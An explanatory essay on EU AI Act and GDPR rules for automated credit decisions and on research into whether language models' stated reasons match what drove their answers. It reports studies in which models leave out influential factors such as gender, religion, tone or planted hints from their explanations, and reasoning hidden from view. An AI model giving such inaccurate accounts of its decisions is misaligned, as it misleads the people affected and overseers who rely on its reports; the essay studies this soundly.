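The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which includes language models but excludes tables of points drawn up entirely by hand. Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk category if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people. A model that copies the figures from Ana's payslips into a table might therefore be exempt, but the model that gave her a score of 54 would be high-risk.

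Most duties fall on either the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, or the deployer, which uses it. A bank is only a deployer if it buys a finished scoring system, but it is also the provider if it builds its own scoring tool on a general-purpose language model. Under Article 25, a bank also becomes the provider if it uses a general chatbot to score applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then give the bank the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

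### What the provider must build in

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which circumstances can create risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A vendor would have to tell the bank what a score of 54 means, for instance how often people with that score failed to repay, but Article 13 does not entitle Ana to see the instructions.

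Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Experiments would have to test whether such people catch many errors. Article 14 does not require a person to decide every application, so a bank could assign trained staff to supervise its model and still refuse Ana's loan automatically. Article 22 GDPR would then apply as before.

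Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum, but providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. A language model that scores the same file 54 in one run and 61 in the next will have difficulty meeting the consistency requirement. Article 15 also allows systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the provider limits the risk of biased outputs influencing later ones. The Court of Justice was stricter about passenger screening, where it excluded systems that change their own criteria without human review.

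### Two rights to an explanation

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people, without being asked, when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

That right is in Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of such a system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It differs from the GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet*:

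| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller that made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| Field | Any | The uses in Annex III, with some exceptions |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
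| If a human decides | The right applies only if the score or other output itself counts as an automated decision | The right still applies |

Suppose a loan officer reads Ana's file and the model's score, then refuses her loan. The bank may argue that the decision was not automated and that it owes her nothing under Article 15(1)(h). Under Article 86 it would still have to tell her that a model had scored her, how the officer used the score, and the main reasons for the refusal.

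Article 86 is weaker on the model itself. It mentions the system's role but not its logic, so the bank might say that the officer relied mainly on the 54 without explaining where the 54 came from. Ana could reply that this is not the "clear and meaningful" explanation the article requires. If the score was the main reason, she learns almost nothing until someone explains it. The Court of Justice has interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR as a demanding standard, and she could ask a court to do the same here.

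When an outside vendor runs the model and sells a bank only the score, the vendor may be the deployer while the bank takes the decision. Article 86 assumes that one organisation does both. The court dealt with a similar problem in the SCHUFA case by treating the score as a decision. It could do so again, but the wording of Article 86 leaves the question open.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal, Ana would rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a person makes the decision after reading a model's output, such as an employer who reads a ranking before choosing whom to interview or a welfare officer who reads a summary before deciding.

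### What applies now

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, negotiators agreed on 7 May to delay them, Parliament voted on 16 June and the member states adopted the law on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

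White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that most duties in Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26(11), have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment and credit assessment. Until then, the Act does not oblige Ana's bank to tell her that a model helped assess her, although the GDPR already requires it to disclose automated decisions.

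It is harder to tell whether the delay covers Article 86, because that article is in Chapter IX. If the delay covers only Chapter III, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 takes effect, because Article 6 defines the term and is in Chapter III. It would also be odd if Ana could demand an explanation sixteen months before the bank had to tell her about the model. Both readings are defensible, but a bank that already has to prepare explanations under the GDPR would gain little by refusing one under Article 86.

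*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, points out that the delay did not remove any duties already in force. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics if the scores lead to disadvantages that are disproportionate or arise in an unrelated context. A bank that let a model lower Ana's score because of quarrels with her neighbours could violate the ban. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have also had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. This documentation should help a bank describe its scoring tool, but not explain an individual score.

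### The Commission's new Article 22

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, its bill on the GDPR, on 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed the delay. Article 22 currently gives people a right "not to be subject" to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission wanted it to say that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of three conditions applies. The conditions were still contract, law and explicit consent, but the Commission added that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could take the same decision.

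The Commission argued that its proposal would provide legal certainty. Under Recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company should not have to show that only a machine could take the decision. The law is uncertain on this point, since Austria's Supreme Court has asked the Court of Justice almost exactly this question in the *Universal Versand* case. A mail-order company that would need dozens of employees to check its customers by hand can reasonably want to know the answer before it builds its system. The customer would also keep the right to have a person intervene afterwards.

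*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the new wording turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also saw a move away from the general ban. The two versions are logically close, because "only where" still rules out every automated decision that meets none of the conditions. The Commission's version also removes the doubt about whether people must first invoke their right. The difference would depend on how courts read the conditions, since they tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

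EDRi's criticism of the contract condition is stronger. Automation normally counts as necessary only if no less intrusive way would achieve the same aim. EDRi argues that if a human alternative no longer matters, a company can design its service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary. An employer whose staff could read 300 applications in a few days would struggle to call automation necessary today, but under the Commission's wording, the option of having staff read them would hardly count. The argument from legal certainty is convincing when a customer wants to pay by invoice at midnight, but much less so when someone applies for a job, and the proposal treats the two cases alike.

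Recital 38 contains one limit that could matter for language models. When several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one. If a bank's twelve-item scorecard predicts defaults as well as a language model that reads applicants' letters, the bank should use the scorecard. But this limit is only in a recital, and the bank could claim that the language model predicts slightly better.

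### The governments' drafts and Parliament

The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, initially rejected the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the Council's presidency had deleted the amendment and recital 38 from its February draft, leaving Article 22 as it was.

By 21 May the amendment had been reworded. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again gives people "the right not to be subject" to automated decisions, which answers the objection that the earlier wording had replaced a prohibition with a permission. It also restates the safeguards, including human intervention and the right to contest the decision. But its recital 38 still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take, which keeps much of what the Commission wanted for contracts.

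If that point ends up only in a recital, companies will get less certainty than the Commission promised. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, made a similar complaint in June about other parts of the bill that the governments had largely moved into recitals and guidance.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Press coverage focused on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. The May draft shows which way the governments were leaning on Article 22, but it was not their final position.

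Parliament has not adopted a position. It gave the bill jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a common text with the governments only after that. For now, a bank that automates refusals has to comply with the existing Article 22.

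### Which parts of the rulings would survive

The SCHUFA ruling would largely still apply under either version. The Court of Justice based it on the terms "decision", "solely" and "similarly significantly affects", which both the Commission's text and the May draft keep. A score on which a bank draws strongly would still be an automated decision. A credit agency would gain little from the looser contract condition, because the obstacle in the KSV1870 case was that the agency had no contract with the consumer.

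The right to an explanation would also survive, since the court found it in Article 15(1)(h), which the May draft does not change, but changes to Article 12(5) could make it harder to use. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Ana wants to know why she was refused a loan, and a bank might argue that her request has little to do with data protection. The May draft is safer for her because the bank would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include people who provoke a refusal to claim compensation, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. It also mentions requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a bank might try to use against an applicant gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

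The SyRI judgment rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, and the passenger data ruling rests on the PNR Directive and the Charter. Amending the GDPR would not change any of these instruments. The Charter would also limit how broadly courts could interpret the new contract condition.

The strict reading of "necessary" is the most vulnerable to legislative change. If the Court of Justice decides in *Universal Versand* that the automation itself must be necessary, but legislators then adopt the Commission's wording, companies could again rely on the contract exception for later decisions. They would still have to explain those decisions and have a person reconsider them on request.

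## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

However legislators change Article 22, a bank that refuses loans automatically will still have to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The cheapest way to do this is to ask the language model for its reasons, or to send the applicant its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Experiments since 2023 have found that such texts often leave out facts that changed the answer, including in decisions about loans and job applicants. Other experiments have found that they contain real information about how a model decides. A bank could therefore use them as a first draft of its explanation, but it would have to check them.

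### How researchers test a stated reason

A language model has no table of points against which to check its stated reasons, so researchers test them indirectly. They change one fact in the input, run the model again to see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentioned that fact. They call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

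Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two faults. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, as in the nursing example. An unsound explanation cites a factor that had no influence. Both groups of researchers combine the two faults in one score:

causal effect of a fact = how much the model's answers shift when the fact changes

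explanation-implied effect of a fact = share of explanations that cite it as a reason

faithfulness = correlation between the two effects across all the facts in the input

When there are only two possible answers, Luo and colleagues measure the shift as the change in the probability of either one. In the nursing example, swapping the genders raised the older candidate's chances from 26 to 70 percent, so gender had a causal effect of 0.44. Its explanation-implied effect was 0. A faithfulness score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the facts that matter, and a negative score means they tend to cite the wrong ones.

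*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that such tests do not suit explanations that models write themselves, and that a single run proves little because outputs vary. Repeated runs deal with that variation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer. A chain of thought may well describe some steps correctly and omit the fact that decided the outcome. But that omission would matter a great deal to Ana, the loan applicant, who is entitled to know which of her data the bank used.

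### From planted hints to frontier models

Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. According to Matton and colleagues, they asked models ambiguous questions about two people who differed in, for example, race or wealth, and added weak evidence that made one person a slightly more plausible answer. They found that models could use this evidence to justify choices that social bias had influenced. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general, because their faithfulness depends on the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

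In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* extended the tests to models that reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The models often followed a hint without crediting it in their explanations. Luo and colleagues repeated this measurement in 2026 with two small open models. After a correction for chance, one model credited the hint in about 23 percent of such cases and the other in about 12 percent.

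The same year as Anthropic's paper, Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 of Turpin's questions, with 50 answers to each. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide margins of error. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected them strongly. This hidden influence was partly a safety measure, since GPT-4o almost always declined to choose when the question mentioned wealth, giving ambiguity as the reason, but often chose the man asking for help once the researchers removed that information. An explanation can be unfaithful even if the hidden factor made the answer more cautious.

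Frontier models still often fail to report what influenced their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on quiz questions that came with an answer suggested by the user. A suggestion counted as influential if a model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four runs without it. Each model had to add a line about what it had relied on. Nine of the eleven credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 percent, but it also credited the suggestion in 23 percent of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

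A bank can easily create a similar situation. If a branch employee adds "seems unreliable to me" to Ana's file, the comment may determine her score without appearing in the model's explanation.

A model's chain of thought is more informative than its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced twelve open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither. A bank that keeps the chain of thought can catch some omissions by comparing it with the draft letter. Ana could probably also request the chain of thought, since the bank generated it about her.

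Sending her only the text would not be enough, because it can be too long and confusing to meet the court's standard and can omit the decisive fact. Research published in late 2026 by OpenAI (Wang and colleagues) and the UK AI Security Institute also indicates that models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning.

### Loans and job applications

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a task much closer to a credit decision than quiz questions with planted hints. Seven models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model proposed factors that might influence the decision and wrote two versions of each application, for instance one in a formal tone and one in an informal tone. The researchers recorded how often the decision changed and whether the reasoning text gave the altered factor as a reason. They counted a factor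 as unmentioned if the text cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases in which the decision changed.

| What raised approvals without being mentioned | Models affected | Increase in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Signs of good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority ethnicity, or a name suggesting it | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
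| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

In one pair of applications with identical debts and income, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The explanation for the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the explanation for the approval described it as outweighed by good creditworthiness. Neither gave religion as a reason. The refusal would have seemed sensible to anyone who read it alone.

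The same method found influences on hiring decisions that the models did not mention. Five of the seven models favoured women when deciding whom to interview, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by about 3 to 5 points.

The direction of these effects is less certain than their existence, because rewriting an application to change one fact can accidentally change others. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that an unmentioned factor may be a legitimate one. Most applicants would have received the same decision in either version, but a shift of 3.7 points still amounts to more than 90 additional approvals per 2,500 applications. Applicants whose result depended on the unmentioned fact would have received a false explanation. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographic facts much more often than the others, sometimes to call them irrelevant.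 Mentioning a fact therefore does not prove that the model treated it as described.

Models can also get the direction of a factor wrong. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on real loan records from the American platform LendingClub. The researchers asked the models whether facts such as a borrower's debt-to-income ratio help or hurt an application, and compared the replies with SHAP, a feature attribution method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. For the two facts they examined closely, the replies mostly agreed with the estimates. However, Gemma 2 9B's reply was that the debt-to-income ratio counts against an applicant, while the estimates suggested that high ratios made its predictions more favourable. SHAP can be wrong, and this was one mismatch in a small model. But a bank that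 used the model's reply to explain a decision might tell an applicant the opposite of what happened.

Refusals often cite something missing, such as proof of income. A bank can test such a reason by adding a payslip and running the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions, where the candidates were possible answers. In one group of small models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. This did not hold for a second group, so whether a stated gap affects the choice seems to vary from model to model.

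### What self-explanations get right

Planted hints are meant to expose failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more favourable question, namely whether a model's explanation helps someone predict its other decisions. They had 18 models answer questions based mostly on real records, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would answer about a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how many of the prediction errors the explanation removed:

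gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of remaining errors that an explanation eliminates, so raising accuracy from 80 to 86 percent is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanation draws on information about its decisions that an outside observer lacks.

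These results are hard to reconcile with the view that self-explanations are just plausible stories. But even the most useful explanations left more than 60 percent of the errors in place, and between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. For the frontier models listed, the figure was roughly 6 to 9 percent. If this rate applied to a bank's refusal letters, 60 to 90 of every 1,000 would badly mislead the recipient. Each of those people has an individual right to an explanation, so better letters to other applicants would not help them.

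A second positive result concerns the weights that models give to different facts. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional characters. Each character chose between options of one kind, such as flats, by weighing five attributes. The weights were random numbers between −100 and 100 and never appeared in the training data, so the models could learn them only from the choices.

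The researchers then worked out the models' actual weights from thousands of new choices and, in separate sessions, asked the models to report them. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense could not explain this result, because the reports of the original models, which had not been taught these weights, had almost no connection with them. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, respectively. They also rose for choices where the researchers had not taught the models any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

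No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar benefit from training. They taught a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to credit a suggestion only when it had changed the answer. Its accuracy at this on new questions rose from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.86. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its chain of thought worked much less well, because the acknowledgement did not carry over to the final answer.

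A bank could train its model in the same way if the supplier allows it. But Plunkett and colleagues asked about five attributes they had listed themselves. Ana's file contains letters and emails, and a bank that asks only about income and payment record will not learn that her tone mattered. The reported weights also describe a model's general preferences, not how it reached one decision. To train the model and check its reports, the bank would also need to measure the real influences. It could then put those measurements directly in the letter.

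### A fluent letter that fails

Suppose Ana's bank asks its model to explain her score and sends her the result:

> Thank you for applying for a loan. We gave your application a score of 54, and we require at least 60. You made two late payments in the past year, which suggests that your monthly budget is already tight. You have also been in your current job for only eight months, so your income is not yet well established. We would be happy to consider a new application once you have a longer record of on-time payments and steady employment.

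The facts about Ana are correct. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, checks whether a model's assessments are consistent with the résumé. Ana's letter would pass a similar check against her file. But as the audit acknowledges, this consistency does not show that an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

A better check uses the same version of the model, prompt and settings that produced the refusal. The bank runs Ana's file 100 times, changes one thing, runs it another 100 times, and then does the same for the next fact. It also counts how often the explanations cite each fact. The results might look like this:

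| Change to Ana's file | Refusals before | Refusals after | Explanations that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 80 | 40 | 95% |
| Five years in her job instead of eight months | 80 | 78 | 90% |
| Formal letter instead of an informal one | 80 | 50 | 2% |

The late payments mattered, as the bank told her. Her short time in the job made no measurable difference, since a gap of two refusals could easily be due to chance. The tone of her letter mattered a lot, but the bank never mentioned it. By the formula above, the faithfulness score for these three facts is −0.22.

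This letter would fail the *Dun & Bradstreet* test because it does not describe the principles the bank actually applied to Ana's data. It also makes the refusal harder for her to contest. She might send an employment contract to show that her job is secure, which would hardly change her score, instead of objecting that her writing style has nothing to do with repaying a loan. The bank cannot avoid the test by asking the model what would have changed the result, because the answer would be another claim to check. Even a true reason may not be enough to help her, since *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) found that people who fix one ground for refusal can still fail on another.

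The bank could first estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision and then write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about another model's decision. The letter gives the applicant's estimated credit risk as 70 percent, far above the 25 percent limit, and the length of the loan as the main reason. The researchers had given Claude SHAP estimates of each fact's contribution, so they could check the letter against them, and it was accurate. It reads as smoothly as Ana's. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluency can make an ungrounded explanation of a credit decision more persuasive than the correct one.

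Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their method deletes every fact that the model did not give as a reason, has the model decide again on the shortened file, and uses the second answer. In tests with planted hints, this raised faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The improvement was smaller and less certain on questions about social bias, partly because one model gave different facts as reasons from run to run.

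In Ana's case, the bank would replace her letter with a neutral summary and score her again. It would have to do this before deciding, not when she asks for an explanation. The method also doesn't rule out stated reasons that had no influence, so the second letter might still cite her eight months in the job.

### Human officials misreport their reasons too

A bank could reply that people are no better at giving their real reasons. A loan officer may sincerely believe that he refused Ana because of her late payments when the real reason was that her letter irritated him. Psychologists have debated such errors since Nisbett and Wilson's work in 1977. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best correlation found between the weights people say they give to factors in a decision and the weights they actually give is about 0.80, close to the 0.75 that models reached after training. *Deep opacity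 and AI* (2025) argues that the GDPR requires of machines only what society requires of people, which is that they be able to justify their decisions to some extent.

The unreliability of people's own explanations is a good argument against demanding a perfect account of every influence, but it is a weak legal defence for a bank that automates its refusals. The Court of Justice made no exception for explanations that are as unreliable as a person's.

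The bank might argue instead that its refusal was justified, whatever the model did. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue for justifiable rather than explainable AI. People often assess an official's decision in a similar way, asking whether the stated grounds are true and sufficient without investigating the official's thoughts. Two late payments might well justify refusing a loan, but if they played no part in the refusal, they do not explain how the bank reached it.

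The bank also has less of an excuse than the officer. It can run the model hundreds of times on slightly different versions of Ana's file, whereas an officer who sees the file again will remember it. If the model penalises informal letters, it may do so for thousands of applicants, and a bank that tests for this can correct the problem for all of them.

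## Explaining a decision by changing its inputs

A bank can check its model's stated reasons by changing Ana's file and running the model again. It could also use those results, instead of the stated reasons, to explain the decision. This doesn't require the model's weights, so it works even if the bank can reach the model only over the internet. A counterfactual explanation would tell Ana what would have got her the loan, and under paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet* that can be enough. Feature attribution, which gives each fact in her file a share of the score, is closer to what Germany's Federal Court of Justice demanded of SCHUFA.

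### The smallest change that would get Ana the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals because people can use them without understanding a model's internal logic. The method looks for the smallest change to the input that gets the person over the threshold. If x is Ana's file, x' is a changed version of it and f is the model, the bank has to solve

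minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') ≥ 60

where d measures the distance between two files. In practice, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell search for the x' that minimises

λ × (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

where y' is the target score. The first part penalises files that miss the target, and the second penalises files that differ a lot from Ana's. The search raises λ step by step, so that missing the target costs more and more, until the score is close enough.

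The bank also has to decide how much extra income is as big a change as one late payment. The three researchers suggest measuring each change against how much that fact usually varies:

d(x, x') = Σ_k |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k

Here k indexes the facts in the file, and MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical applicant is from the median for that fact. Suppose MAD_k is 500 euros for monthly income and 1 for the number of late payments. An extra 200 euros a month is then a change of 0.4, and one fewer late payment is a change of 1.

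Because a language model can give the same file different scores, the bank runs each version 50 times. In an invented example, the results are:

| Change to Ana's file | Distance | Runs in which she passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 of 50 |
| 200 euros more income a month | 0.4 | 9 of 50 |
| One late payment instead of two | 1.0 | 41 of 50 |
| 900 euros more income a month | 1.8 | 44 of 50 |

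The extra 200 euros is the smallest change, but it makes no clear difference, since chance alone could easily explain the rise from 6 passes to 9. Having one fewer late payment is the smallest change in the table that usually gets Ana the loan. The statement "with one late payment instead of two, you would have passed" held in 82 percent of the 50 runs, and the bank should tell her so. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 90 percent, and the bank would need about 230 runs to know it to within five points.

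A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical results. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for the smallest changes to those inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. When the measure ignored how widely each input varies, the search gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an 8.4. Adjusting the measure for the spread of each input made the grades realistic again.

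The search also produced counterfactuals that changed black students' race to white, which revealed that the network treated black students worse. But race may still have mattered when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. A true statement about Ana's late payments therefore does not show that her name had no effect on the decision.

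### Dividing up the score

Ana may also want to know whether her late payments hurt her more than her short time in the job. Shapley values, a method from game theory on which the attribution method SHAP is based, can answer this. The bank runs four versions of her file and averages the scores, which in another invented example are:

| Version of the file | Average score |
|---|---|
| No late payments, several years in the job | 70 |
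| Two late payments, several years in the job | 60 |
| No late payments, eight months in the job | 66 |
| Two late payments, eight months in the job | 54 |

Together, the two facts lower Ana's score by 16 points. The late payments' share of that drop depends on which fact the bank adds first. They lower the score by 10 points, from 70 to 60, when added to the clean file, and by 12, from 66 to 54, when added to the file that already has the short job. Their Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −11. The short job lowers the score by 4 points if added first and 6 if added second, so its value is −5. The two values add up to −16, the gap between Ana's score and the clean file's.

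With n facts, the value of fact i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other facts and v(S) is the score when the facts in S have Ana's values and the rest have the clean file's. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

Chance affects these figures too. If single scores typically fall about 5 points from their average, running each version 50 times puts the −11 within about 1.4 points of its true value. With one run of each, it could be off by about 10 points, and the short job could appear to matter more than the late payments.

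The result also depends on which file the bank compares with Ana's. If the bank chose a typical applicant's file that scores 62 instead of a clean file that scores 70, it would have only 8 points to divide up, and the late payments might seem minor. The bank has to state in its explanation which comparison it made.

### What attribution shows about credit models

Each additional fact doubles the number of versions. Two facts produce four versions, but 21 produce more than two million, so researchers test only a sample. When AlMarri and colleagues tested small language models on LendingClub loans with 21 facts each, they added the facts in four random orders and filled in those not yet added with values from five representative applicants. This took about 440 calls to the model per applicant, compared with about 2,205 for another common variant of SHAP. If a bank repeated every call 50 times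 to average out random variation, the explanation in one refusal letter would take about 22,000 calls.

The language models relied on many of the same facts as LightGBM, a conventional model trained on the same records, but not to the same extent. Loan length was the third most important fact for LightGBM but had almost no influence on two of the three language models. A bank therefore can't use figures from its old scoring system to explain a language model's score.

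Attributions can mislead when inputs are closely related. A higher interest rate counted against borrowers in all three language models but in their favour in LightGBM, even though lenders charge risky borrowers more. A likely reason is that the interest rate largely follows from the credit grade, which LightGBM also used. If the grade already accounts for most of the risk, the rate may only correct what remains. A letter telling a borrower "your high interest rate helped you" might describe the calculation correctly and still mislead them.

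AlMarri and colleagues collected replies from the models about whether each fact helps or hurts, but these replies cannot replace such figures. They concerned applicants in general, so they would not explain one person's refusal even if they were right.

Language models can't reliably infer the weights inside another model either. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), language models ranked the most important facts in two conventional credit models. When they weren't given the calculated attributions, their rankings only partly matched the real ones. According to the study, they may choose plausible credit factors from general knowledge, regardless of what the model being explained does.

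Once a bank has calculated the attributions, it can have a language model turn them into a letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* tests this by checking whether each claim in the text matches the attributions. A bank could run the same check on every letter, which would be much easier than checking a reason the model generated itself.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

Asking the model what would have changed its decision would take less work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this approach with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. The models predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether houses cost more than 1.5 million dollars and whether patients had heart disease. Each case had two to four facts, so the researchers could run every possible combination, between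 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and find the smallest change that would alter each decision.

They then asked each model to alter a case so that its own prediction would change, and checked the altered case in a new session. The models usually succeeded, but they made much larger changes than necessary. All of o3's suggestions worked, but they overshot by 16 percent of the largest possible distance on the income task, 42 percent on house prices and 50 percent on heart disease. When asked what would make a house expensive, o3 often chose the highest possible value for every input. A bank that used such an answer might tell Ana that she would have got the loan with no late payments, twice her income and twenty years in her job. That is probably true, but she still wouldn't know why she was refused.

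When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, most suggestions no longer worked. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in only 15 percent of cases, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task. In a letter, this second kind of error would be worse, because the bank might tell Ana that another 50 euros a month would have been enough when she would have needed 900.

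Chance does not explain the failures. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income task with 50 wordings of the instructions, and 91 percent of its failed suggestions failed with every wording. Measuring distance was not the main problem either, since the reasoning models picked the closest of four cases at least 98 percent of the time. In 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model had made the decision. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

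The newest model tested came out in spring 2025, so current models may do better. But these tasks were simple, and a real loan file contains many more than four facts. The results can be consistent with the later finding by Mayne and colleagues that explanations help others predict a model's decisions, although the two seem to conflict. A model may correctly describe which facts tend to count against people and still misstate the threshold at which its decision changes, which a counterfactual has to get right.

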